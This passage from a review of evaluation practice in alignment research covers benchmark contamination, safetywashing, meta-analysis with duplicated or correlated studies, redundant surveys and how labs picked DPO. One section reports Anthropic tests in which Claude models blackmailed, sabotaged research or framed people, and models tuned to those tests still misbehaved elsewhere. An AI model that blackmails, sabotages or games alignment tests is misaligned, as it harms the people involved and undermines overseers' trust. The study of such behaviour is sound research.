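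Later in 2024, Nathan Lambert found that several leading reward models had been trained on data containing RewardBench prompts. His note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, lists 673 benchmark prompts that share a sequence of at least seven words with the Skywork preference data. About 79% of them are maths or coding prompts. The overlap seems to have been accidental. The Skywork team used prompts generated by Llama 3.1 405B, and Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the benchmark prompts.

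Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, found the same problem in other popular data sets. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts by the count in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which gives these shares:

| Preference data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 27% |
| Skywork 80K, original | 673 | 23% |
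| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 460 | 15% |
| Nectar | 381 | 13% |

The one direct test suggests that the overlap did not raise the scores. When Liu and colleagues retrained their two reward models on the cleaned data, the scores rose slightly, from 92.5% to 93.1% and from 93.8% to 94.3%. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference. A shared prompt may not help much unless the training data also contain similar answers with the same preference. The retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop, which could have contributed to the rise.

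There is better evidence of overfitting for a later Skywork model, which in 2025 had the top score on all the main reward-model benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, tested it on 154 questions from one of them, JudgeBench. The prompts ask for the letter of the answer five times in a row, such as "KKKKK", although the letter also appears elsewhere in the response. Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which should not have affected which answer was correct:

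| Skywork reward model | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 2, extra data | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 2 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, version 2 | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |

The top model lost about 21 questions and the others seven to nine, so the top model had apparently learned something specific to the format. Skywork did not release the training data, so Wang could not tell whether it contained the test questions or only similar ones.

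Training on prompts similar to a benchmark's can raise a model's score substantially without any copying. Arena-Hard resembles the prompts people enter on Chatbot Arena. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The model may have become better at answering Arena users, but a reader who took the score as a measure of general quality would overestimate the improvement.

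*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to the original benchmark. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and the team checked all prompts for overlap with twenty common tests. Most items have one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. New categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions and questions with several equally good answers.

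Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but most of that drop need not come from inflation in the old scores. Suppose a reward model ranks the good answer above any single bad one 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will rank the good answer above all three bad ones in a RewardBench 2 question only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The extra bad answers alone would then lower its score by 17 points.

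More tellingly, the two benchmarks agreed less closely on other developers' models than on those Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. The researchers suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the original benchmark. Both versions remain in use, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on each.

### Benchmarks that track something else

A higher score can be poor evidence of better alignment even when it isn't due to luck or tricks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether common safety benchmarks mainly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a company could train a larger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety.

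The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They put all the tests on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best separated the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

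| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, rated by a model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preference between answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups | 0.33 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
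| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By this measure, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Where the correlation is negative, more capable models tended to do worse, so a good score for sycophancy is unlikely to be a by-product of building a more capable model.

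These correlations describe differences between models, but most papers on alignment methods compare versions of one model, where a benchmark can behave differently. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which depends on both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.96 across models, but among versions of a single model with about the same accuracy, it may well isolate the quality of the confidence estimates. So a high correlation is a good reason to doubt a company's claim that its new, larger model is safer, but a weaker reason to doubt that a new loss function improved a given model.

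A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, since more capable models might really be more truthful. The sample is small, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so anyone applying these figures to current models would need to recalculate them.

The wider issue is construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks from psychology: tests of the same quality should agree with one another, and they should agree less with tests of different qualities. The benchmarks at the top of the table do poorly on the second check.

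Bean and colleagues found that only 53% of the papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks, about 8% of the total, as often targeting contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A paper without evidence of construct validity may still contain a good test, but readers have to trust that it does.

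### Training towards an alignment test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers an unusually direct comparison between a better test score and better behaviour. The researchers tried to reduce the misconduct Anthropic had seen in its blackmail tests. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

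The researchers first deliberately trained the model on dilemmas like those in the test, generating thousands and keeping only responses in which the model behaved well. Later versions also had the model explain its ethical reasoning. The researchers then tried a quite different set of conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the test |
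|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows score similarly well on the test, but the scores don't show which improved more generally. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of behaviour. The model trained on advice did better on an earlier version of those audits, despite being trained on about one twenty-eighth as much data.

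The released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas similar to the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

All of this evidence comes from one company's models. The audits are also a limited set of tests, so a developer who tuned a model to them could weaken them in the same way. Anthropic still used the blackmail scenarios in this 2026 research, but Claude Opus 4.5 already scored 0% on them, so they can no longer show whether later models are better.

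### Do the rankings survive?

Shared benchmarks are still useful. If every team used its own prompts and judge, readers could hardly compare papers. The large change in DPO's own score between two teams' papers was visible only because both teams had used AlpacaEval 2. Inflation also doesn't change a ranking if it raises every method's score by the same amount.

Rankings are reliable when the differences between models are large. Dubois and colleagues compared the ranking of 38 models on AlpacaEval, a cheap automatic test, with their ranking on Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. The rank correlation was 0.94 before the length correction and 0.98 after it. The rankings may agree partly because both tests track general capability. In Wang's experiment, too, deleting the repeated letters lowered every score but left most of the order unchanged.

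Noise is much more likely to reverse the ranking of two methods when the difference between them is small. If one method is truly 10 points better than another and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the worse method will score higher about once in a million comparisons. If the true gap is one point, it will score higher 32% of the time.

Unequal effort also causes ranking errors. If one team publishes the best of 20 attempts and another publishes its only attempt, the first team's method will usually rank higher even if it is two points worse. The top places are especially prone to error, because a method with an inflated score is more likely to reach them. In Wang's table, only the top two models changed places, though the final gap between them was just five questions.

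RLHF results support the rankings less than the correlation with Chatbot Arena does. Frick and colleagues found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when used for RLHF. They were introducing a competing benchmark, but RewardBench 2 reports a related problem with its own benchmark.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to a prompt. Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to choose better answers (a correlation of 0.87). They then used 17 of the reward models to train language models with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% gave similarly good results if they came from the same model family as the language model and had suitable training data. Some of the highest scorers came from a different family and gave worse results. For RLHF, the benchmark could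 help a team rule out poor reward models, but it could not reliably identify the best one.

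## How do repeated results distort reviews and meta-analyses?

A systematic review is an attempt to find every study on a question, judge the reliability of each, and bring the results together using openly stated methods. Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of separate studies into one estimate. Meta-analysis could be a good way to deal with lucky runs and small gains, since chance errors in different studies tend to cancel out. Errors don't cancel out if one experiment is included in the average several times, or if all the studies share the same fault.

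### How a meta-analysis weights its studies

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes the standard handbook. In its chapter on statistics, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe two stages. Reviewers first express every study's result in the same way, for example as the difference between two methods' win rates. They then take a weighted average of these effects. The most common weight is the inverse of the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

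pooled effect = Σ(effect / SE²) / Σ(1 / SE²)

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between a study's result and the truth if chance is the only source of error. Suppose one team finds that a new training method gains 2 points, with a standard error of 1, and another finds a gain of 7 points, with a standard error of 2. The weights, 1 / SE², are 1 and 0.25, so the pooled gain is 3.0 points, compared with 4.5 in a simple average. The standard error of the pooled gain is 1 / √Σ(1 / SE²), here 0.89, which is slightly smaller than the first team's 1.

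Suppose four studies find effects of 6, 1, 0 and 1, each with a variance of 1. Their average is 2.0, with a standard error of 0.50. If the first study has been published three times and the reviewers don't notice, they will average six numbers (6, 6, 6, 1, 0 and 1) and get 3.3. The formula gives a standard error of 0.41 because it treats the six results as independent. But half the weight is on one experiment and a sixth on each of the others, so the variance is (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 1/3, and the true standard error is 0.58. The copies have therefore made the estimate less precise while lowering its reported standard error.

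Results as far apart as 6 and 0 would usually lead reviewers to choose a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. The next table uses the simplest version, by DerSimonian and Laird:

| Studies entered | Average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, each once | 2.0 | 1.35 | −0.7 to 4.7 |
| The same four, the first entered three times | 3.3 | 1.20 | 1.0 to 5.7 |

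The average rises just as much under the more conservative model as it did before. The interval no longer includes zero, so including two unnoticed copies has made the review's inconclusive result statistically significant.

Duplicate copies of a study bias the average only if its result differs from the average of the other studies. If the study with an effect of 0 had appeared three times, the average would have fallen to 1.3. The direction of the bias in a real literature depends on which studies researchers publish more than once.

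### Duplicated trials in medicine

In *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997) examined how repeated results distort the evidence on ondansetron, a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery. While reviewing the drug, they noticed that one large trial had been published three times, so they collected every full report of a randomised trial they could find. Of the 84 reports, 14 repeated data from nine trials that had already been reported elsewhere. The reports appeared to cover 11,980 patients who had taken the drug, but the actual number was 8,645.

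They then measured the effect on the most heavily duplicated comparison, a 4 mg dose against a placebo, using the number needed to treat. This is how many patients must take the drug to prevent one of them from vomiting, so a lower number means a more effective drug.

| Reports included | Reports | Number needed to treat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials published only once | 16 | 9.5 | 6.9 to 15 |
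| Original reports of trials that were repeated | 3 | 3.9 | 3.3 to 4.8 |
| Repeat reports of those three trials | 6 | 3.3 | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| All originals | 19 | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.9 |
| Originals and repeats together | 25 | 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.6 |

The repeated trials were the ones in which the drug looked best. Including the copies lowered the number needed to treat from 6.4 to 4.9, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as overestimating the drug's effect by 23%. Measured by patients helped, the overestimate is 31%, because a number needed to treat of 6.4 means that the drug helps about 15.6 patients in every 100, and 4.9 means about 20.4.

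None of the copies clearly referred to the original, and some were hard to recognise. Four pairs of reports on identical trials had no author in common. Other copies gave different patient numbers, added a new treatment group, or mixed old data with data from another trial. The researchers had to write to the authors to confirm suspected copies, and for two trials they never received a reply.

This is strong evidence that duplication can badly distort a meta-analysis, but weak evidence about how much it usually does. The researchers chose this drug after seeing a duplicate, and they chose this dose because it had the most duplication. The drug's manufacturer had apparently sponsored all nine repeated trials, which may explain why favourable trials were repeated.

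*Different patterns of duplicate publication* (von Elm, Poglia and colleagues, 2004), a broader study, suggests a lower rate. It covered 141 systematic reviews in anaesthesia and pain relief. In 56 of them, the reviewers reported duplicates, finding 103 duplicates of 78 main articles. Most of these main articles had appeared twice, but two had appeared five times. Of the 1,234 articles in the 56 reviews, 65 (5.3%) were covert duplicates, which didn't refer to the main article. The true rate could be higher, since this figure includes only the duplicates that reviewers caught, but the rate across the field could also be lower, since the figure leaves out the 85 reviews that reported no duplicates.

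Von Elm and colleagues sorted the duplicates by whether their samples and outcomes matched those of the main article. The table's last column gives invented equivalents from alignment research.

| Sample and outcomes | Duplicates | Possible equivalent in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same sample, same outcomes | 21 | The same runs and scores under a new title |
| The same, with several articles combined | 16 | Two workshop papers merged into a conference paper |
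| Same sample, different outcomes | 24 | Accuracy in one paper and refusals in another |
| Larger sample, same outcomes | 11 | Old runs plus a few more random seeds |
| Smaller sample, same outcomes | 11 | One model's results taken from a larger comparison |
| Different sample, different outcomes | 20 | Old and new runs mixed, on another benchmark |

Only 37 of the 103 duplicates repeated both the sample and the outcomes of the main article. The rest would be harder to spot by comparing results. Author names would not have helped much either, because 64% of the duplicates had an author list that differed partly or completely from the main article's. Other researchers cited the duplicates about as often as the main articles (a median of 1.7 times a year, compared with 2.1).

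Double-counting can also happen when nobody has published anything twice. Surgeons in different hospitals often analyse the same patient registry, and each may write a legitimate paper about it. *New world of big data* (2025) examines this problem in research on blood clots after weight-loss surgery, where the overlap lowered the estimated rate of clots by about 22%. It proposes comparing each paper's data source, dates and inclusion criteria to find patients who may have been counted twice. Registries are probably a closer parallel to alignment research than the ondansetron trials, since alignment teams also draw openly on a few public data sets.

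### When papers share a model, data or judge

Two DPO papers that share a base model, preference pairs and judge are not duplicates if each team did its own training, but their errors are likely to be correlated. The amount of evidence in a group of such papers depends on r, the correlation between the errors of any two results. If there are k papers with equally precise results, then:

effective number of studies = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

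Ten papers count as ten independent ones when the correlation r between their results is 0, as one when r is 1, and as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6, when r is 0.6. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each result has variance v, the average of k independent results has variance v / k, and correlation multiplies this by 1 + (k − 1)r.

| Correlation r | 10 papers are worth | 100 papers are worth | Upper limit |
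|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of papers can't exceed 1 / r, however many papers there are. The value r = 0.6 is only illustrative, as there appears to be no published estimate of r for papers on DPO variants.

A value like 0.6 could arise as follows. Suppose a variant's true gain over DPO varies across setups (combinations of base model, training data and judge) with a variance of 3, and each paper adds its own error from random seeds and tuning, with a variance of 2. Two papers that use the same setup share the setup's effect but not the error from seeds and tuning, so the correlation r between their results is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. The average of ten papers from one setup has a variance of 3 + 2/10 = 3.2. The average of two papers from different setups has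 a variance of 5/2 = 2.5, so the two papers provide better evidence than the ten.

The value of r also depends on the question. Ten papers with the same setup may be close to ten independent tests of whether the variant beats DPO on one Llama model with one judge, because the setup is part of that question. Most of the ten add little evidence on whether the variant is better in general, because the shared setup is then a shared source of error.

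Many DPO papers share a setup, and new ones continue to appear. For example, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) introduces CPO and tests it on Llama-3-8B Instruct with UltraFeedback data, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. It reports a gain over DPO of 0.55 points on AlpacaEval 2, or about four of the 805 prompts.

Results within a single paper are correlated too, because researchers usually compare all their variants with the same baseline. If the DPO run scores 2 points too low by chance, every variant appears to gain 2 extra points. When all the runs are independent and equally noisy, the shared baseline alone gives any two gains a correlation of 0.5. The large comparison by Li measured 19 variants against one set of DPO runs. Its 19 gains could therefore provide only as much evidence as about two independent ones (19 / (1 + 18 × 0.5) = 1.9) on whether variants beat DPO on average.

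### Counting papers for and against

Many readers skip the arithmetic and count how many papers found that a method works, which statisticians call vote counting. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, note that people often do this unknowingly by writing phrases such as "most studies found".

The most common form of vote counting counts a paper in favour only if its result is statistically significant. This can hide a real effect. Suppose a method works, but each study is so small that it has only a 20% chance of a significant result. Out of ten independent studies, about two will be significant. A reader who requires a majority will almost certainly conclude that the method doesn't work, because the chance that six or more are significant is about 0.6%. A meta-analysis of the same ten studies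 would detect the effect about 94% of the time. Adding more small studies makes a majority even less likely. McKenzie and Brennan consider this form of vote counting unacceptable.

They do accept a simpler count, which ignores significance and compares the number of studies that favour the method with the number that favour the alternative. If the method had no effect, each study would be equally likely to favour either, and the chance of at least nine out of ten favouring the method would be about 1%. Nine would therefore be good evidence of some benefit, though the count doesn't measure its size.

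This calculation again assumes that the studies are independent. If the ten papers' errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the chance that nine or more favour a useless method rises from 1% to about 22%. McKenzie and Brennan therefore insist on one result per study or other independent unit. Nine favourable papers on one DPO variant could easily all come from the same favourable setup.

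Selective publication makes the count even less reliable. A team is unlikely to write a paper about its own variant if the variant loses to DPO, so a large majority of variant papers would report a gain even if only a minority of the variants worked.

### Pooled results in alignment and nearby fields

No meta-analysis of alignment training methods seems to have been published, although a short search could easily have missed one. So there is no direct evidence that duplicates have distorted a pooled estimate in this field, and no example of how alignment researchers handle correlated results.

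One example from a neighbouring field is *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025), which pools 20 studies of sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Most of the studies reported several results, so it uses a three-level model, which separates differences between studies from differences within them. The average accuracy was 80% (95% interval 75% to 85%). About 71% of the variation was between studies and 29% within them.

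These shares imply a correlation of about 0.71 between two results from the same study, so ten results from one study would count as about 1.4 independent ones. This estimate can't simply be applied to DPO papers, because it describes raw accuracy, which depends heavily on how hard each data set is. When two methods are compared on the same data, much of that difficulty affects both scores and cancels out.

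*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis of how people respond to artificial agents, also uses a three-level model because some studies supplied several effects for the same outcome. So people who study AI systems are familiar with these methods. But grouping results by study wouldn't account for overlap between two studies that used the same data set.

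Alignment researchers more often summarise the literature in survey papers than in meta-analyses. Surveys describe many methods and report findings in prose, which can make a claim look better supported than it is. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states that studies have shown DPO to be stable, perform well and need little compute. It cites three papers for this, one of which introduced DPO. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) also presents DPO as making training more stable, and mainly cites the same paper for the method. A reader who sees the stability claim in both surveys may think it has been confirmed twice.

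The prose also leaves out the conditions under which a result holds. Xiao and colleagues cite Ivison and colleagues as evidence that DPO performs well and, in the next paragraph, as evidence that it is worse than methods that collect new answers during training. Both claims can be true, but without knowing the size of the gap, the models and the tests, readers can't tell whether the difference should affect their choice of method.

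Tables of scores may seem safer, but combining scores from different papers can be worse than giving none. Two papers discussed above, by Meng and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, tested DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, starting from the same Mistral-7B Base model:

| | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (2024) | 15.1 | 21.5 | +6.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues (2026) | 22.6 | 27.3 | +4.7 |
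| SimPO from 2024, DPO from 2026 | 22.6 | 21.5 | −1.1 |
| SimPO from 2026, DPO from 2024 | 15.1 | 27.3 | +12.2 |

A survey that took each method's score from a different paper could show SimPO losing slightly or winning by 12 points, depending on which papers it used. This is why a meta-analysis starts by calculating the effect within each study.

The same problem would affect a table that included *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. DPO has a win rate of 24.6% in that paper, compared with about 38% to 42% in three other teams' experiments with Llama-3-8B Instruct on the same benchmark. The method's name, CPO, could also cause a mistake, since Xiao and colleagues list an earlier, different method with the same name.

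A survey can avoid pooling scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sorts the methods along three theoretical dimensions and derives some of their weaknesses mathematically, and duplicate papers can't distort those derivations. However, readers still need experiments to learn whether a theoretical difference between two loss functions matters in practice.

### Surveys that cite the same papers

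If several surveys cover mostly the same papers, their agreement is also weak evidence. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* that language models have made such repetition much more common. They collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv between 2020 and 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey", "review", "overview" or "taxonomy". The number of these papers rose every year, and rose faster from about 2022. They also found more than five reviews of one new technology, the Model Context Protocol, posted within about a month.

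One study measured repetition by comparing the reference lists of ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic. On average, two surveys shared around 60–70% of their references. If two surveys each have 100 references and share 65, a reader of the first will find only 35 new ones in the second.

The figure is rough. Lin and colleagues don't name the topic or explain how they chose the ten surveys. The ten surveys form 45 pairs, but these aren't independent observations because each survey is in nine of them. A high overlap could also mean that the reviewers all found the important work, since careful reviews of the same narrow topic should cite many of the same papers.

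In an appendix, Lin and colleagues compare the overlap between surveys over time, which could help to separate good coverage from copying. Surveys on similar topics overlapped by less than 40% before 2022 and more than 60% afterwards, while two surveys chosen at random overlapped by less than 1%. But the comparison is based on "several papers" for each year, with no exact number, and the topics may have changed. A survey of a year-old topic has fewer papers to choose from, which would raise the overlap even if no one used AI.

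They also report that the Jaccard index rose from below 0.3 to above 0.5. This index is the number of references two lists share divided by the number of distinct references in the two lists combined. Two lists of 100 references with 65 in common have an index of 65 / 135, or 0.48. For lists of equal length, an index above 0.5 requires an overlap of more than two-thirds, so the two reported figures are consistent only towards the upper end of the 60–70% range.

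Their third measure, the average similarity in meaning between abstracts, rose from 0.60 in 2022 to 0.84 in 2023, then fell to 0.80 in 2024. This is consistent with the spread of AI writing tools, but the sample size is again unclear.

The count of 10,063 comes from a title search, which picks up papers about peer review and questionnaire surveys and misses surveys with other titles. All computer science submissions were growing, so more surveys don't necessarily mean a larger share of surveys. Lin and colleagues used detection software to identify the role of AI, and two further detectors showed the same acceleration after 2022. But the detectors could share a weakness, such as reacting to a change in writing style, so their agreement doesn't count as three independent confirmations.

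Surveys have multiplied, and some on the same topic overlap heavily, but the share that is redundant is unknown, both in alignment and in computer science generally. arXiv now accepts computer science review articles only if they have already passed peer review, which should reduce the number of new ones there.

### Counting each experiment once

The most effective remedy is to identify which papers report the same experiment. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024) sets out Cochrane's rule that the unit of a review is the study, not the report. Reviewers must link all the reports of a study. They should keep the later reports, which may contain useful details about the methods, but they must choose which report to use for the results and justify the choice.

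The chapter lists clues that can link two reports: registration numbers, authors, sponsors, location, details of the treatment, numbers of participants and dates. An alignment reviewer could look instead for the exact version of the base model, the preference data, the training settings, the code repository and the baseline scores. A reviewer grouping reports this way would count the Google Research team's workshop and conference papers ranking RLHF algorithms as one study. The reviewer would also need to group Anthropic's three accounts of its blackmail tests, though the results for other companies' models would still be a useful addition.

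Statistical methods can deal with results that overlap only partly. Viechtbauer (2024) points out that the standard random-effects model assumes that the studies' true effects are independent and that their chance errors are too. Two DPO papers with the same setup break the first assumption, because a variant that works well in that setup will do so in both papers. Comparing two variants with the same DPO run breaks the second, because any chance error in that run affects both comparisons.

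Assink and Wibbelink (2023), in *Addressing Dependency in Meta-Analysis*, discuss several ways to handle this. In a multilevel model, each result is a sum of four parts:

result = overall average + group effect + individual effect + chance error

All the results from a group share its group effect. If a group provides many results, the model gives each one less weight, because they partly repeat one another. A multivariate model also includes the correlations between chance errors. Reviewers need to know or estimate those correlations, which papers seldom report.

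Another approach is robust variance estimation, in which reviewers calculate how far each result is from the average, add up these differences within each group, and use the group totals to estimate the standard error. Differences in the same direction within a group then accumulate instead of counting as separate pieces of evidence.

The next table shows these methods applied to the four studies from the start of this section, assuming the reviewers know that the three results of 6 belong to one group. The multilevel model uses the between-study variance from the original random-effects analysis.

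| Method | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple weighting, copies treated as separate studies | 3.3 | 0.41 |
| Robust variance estimation with the same weights | 3.3 | 1.55 |
| Multilevel model | 2.1 | 1.34 |
| Random-effects model after removing the copies | 2.0 | 1.35 |

Robust variance estimation makes the standard error much more realistic, but it leaves the inflated average unchanged unless the reviewers change the weights. The multilevel model also removes most of the inflation in the average. The average stays slightly too high because the model treats the three copies of one measurement as separate measurements of the same group.

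None of these methods can detect duplicates, so reviewers have to identify linked papers before using them. If the reviewers had entered the three copies as different studies, as the author lists might suggest, the multilevel model would have treated them as independent and given 3.3.

For alignment papers, it is also hard to decide how to group the results. One result might share a base model with some papers and a judge with others, so it belongs to two groups. Statistical methods exist for overlapping groups, but they need results from several base models and several judges to separate the effects. If every paper used Llama-3-8B as the base model and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a meta-analysis could not estimate how much the gain would change with another model or judge, and researchers would have to run new experiments to find out.

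Survey writers can also run a simpler check. Deeks and colleagues recommend sensitivity analyses, in which reviewers repeat a calculation with different choices to see whether the conclusion holds. Survey writers could group the papers by setup, keep one comparison from each group, and recalculate the average gain. They could then leave out one setup at a time. If a variant's advantage disappears without the Llama and UltraFeedback experiments, they should present it as a result about that setup, however many papers report it.

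## Do these practices mislead the laboratories that choose alignment methods?

No published study appears to have traced a developer's wrong choice of alignment method to duplicated or incremental papers. Several developers have described how they chose a method, and their reports show where the literature influenced them. They usually tested methods on their own models before adopting one, which gives some protection against exaggerated claims. But they took their candidate methods, starting settings and many of their tests from the same papers, and their own comparisons were often small.

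### From papers to a decision

About 20 DPO variants are in print, and a developer might have time to try three. A variant that appears in many papers is more likely to be chosen, even if most of those papers share one setup. Each weak variant takes up time that the developer could have spent on a better one.

Papers can also influence the default settings in software. Many teams train models with TRL, an open library from Hugging Face. The library's *DPO Trainer* page lists 15 loss functions for preference training, and users can switch between them by changing one setting. The default is the original DPO loss with β at 0.1. Three years of variant papers have added options to the library without replacing that default.

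The other defaults may matter more than the loss. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, DPO scored about seven points lower on AlpacaEval 2 with the default β than with β at 0.01, a larger difference than the usual gap between DPO and SimPO. The library also makes three passes through the training data by default, while the developers discussed below mostly used one. The three-pass default seems to come from Hugging Face's general training software, since the documentation doesn't list it among the settings changed for DPO.

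A developer may also never test a method because the question of whether it works looks settled. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that the DPO paper came out in May 2023, but people took until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked. A team that tried DPO in June and got poor results could reasonably have dropped it. If that team had then described its failure in three papers, other teams might not have tried DPO at all.

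### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tried both PPO and DPO and chose DPO because it needed less compute for large models and "performed better", especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. The report gives no scores for this comparison, so readers can't tell how large the margin was or how carefully Meta tuned PPO.

An academic study from a few months earlier, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), reports that well-tuned PPO beats DPO. Both results could be right, because Meta kept collecting new preference data from its latest models, which reduces one of DPO's main disadvantages, its reliance on old answers.

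Other writers have since repeated Meta's remark. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic research, states that Meta found DPO to need less compute and perform better, but omits the detail about instruction following. Meta's remark and the review's version of it both rest on a single comparison whose results Meta never published.

*Tulu 3* (2024) gives much more detail. It describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit organisation, turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into chat models. Because researchers had published so many improvements to DPO, the team decided to compare several methods itself. It trained an early version of its 8B model on UltraFeedback and averaged the scores over its own set of benchmarks:

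| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model but divides each answer's log ratio by the answer's length in tokens:

N = log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] / |w| − log[π(l) / π_ref(l)] / |l|

loss = −log σ(βN)

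The team settled on a β of 5. Each token in a 50-token answer then has the same weight as in ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1 (5 / 50 = 0.1), and each token in a 500-token answer has a tenth of that weight, so long answers have less of an advantage.

The team adopted length-normalised DPO, the only method that beat the starting model overall. SimPO made the model worse in both attempts, although Meng and colleagues had reported gains.

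The experiment doesn't show that length normalisation improves on DPO's loss. The team tried six settings for the length-normalised version and only one for ordinary DPO. The best length-normalised run made one pass through the data, while the DPO run made three. With three passes and DPO's learning rate, the length-normalised version scored between 46.8 and 55.7, compared with DPO's 55.2. The best run's two-point lead might have come entirely from stopping earlier.

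Papers on DPO variants were still useful. Meng and colleagues had tried adding length normalisation to DPO and found a large improvement in only one setup, where the preference data strongly favoured long answers. Ai2 credits their SimPO paper with finding settings that made the technique work. Ai2 therefore rejected SimPO as a whole but kept its length normalisation. A count of papers for and against SimPO would not have suggested that choice.

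The team later compared DPO with PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly lower, and a run took about 28 hours on two machines, or 14 times the machine time of a DPO run, which took four hours on one. The team hadn't tuned PPO's reward model and acknowledged that PPO might do better with more work, so machine time probably influenced the choice as much as quality did. Ai2 used DPO to train on preferences and kept PPO for tasks where a program could check the answers.

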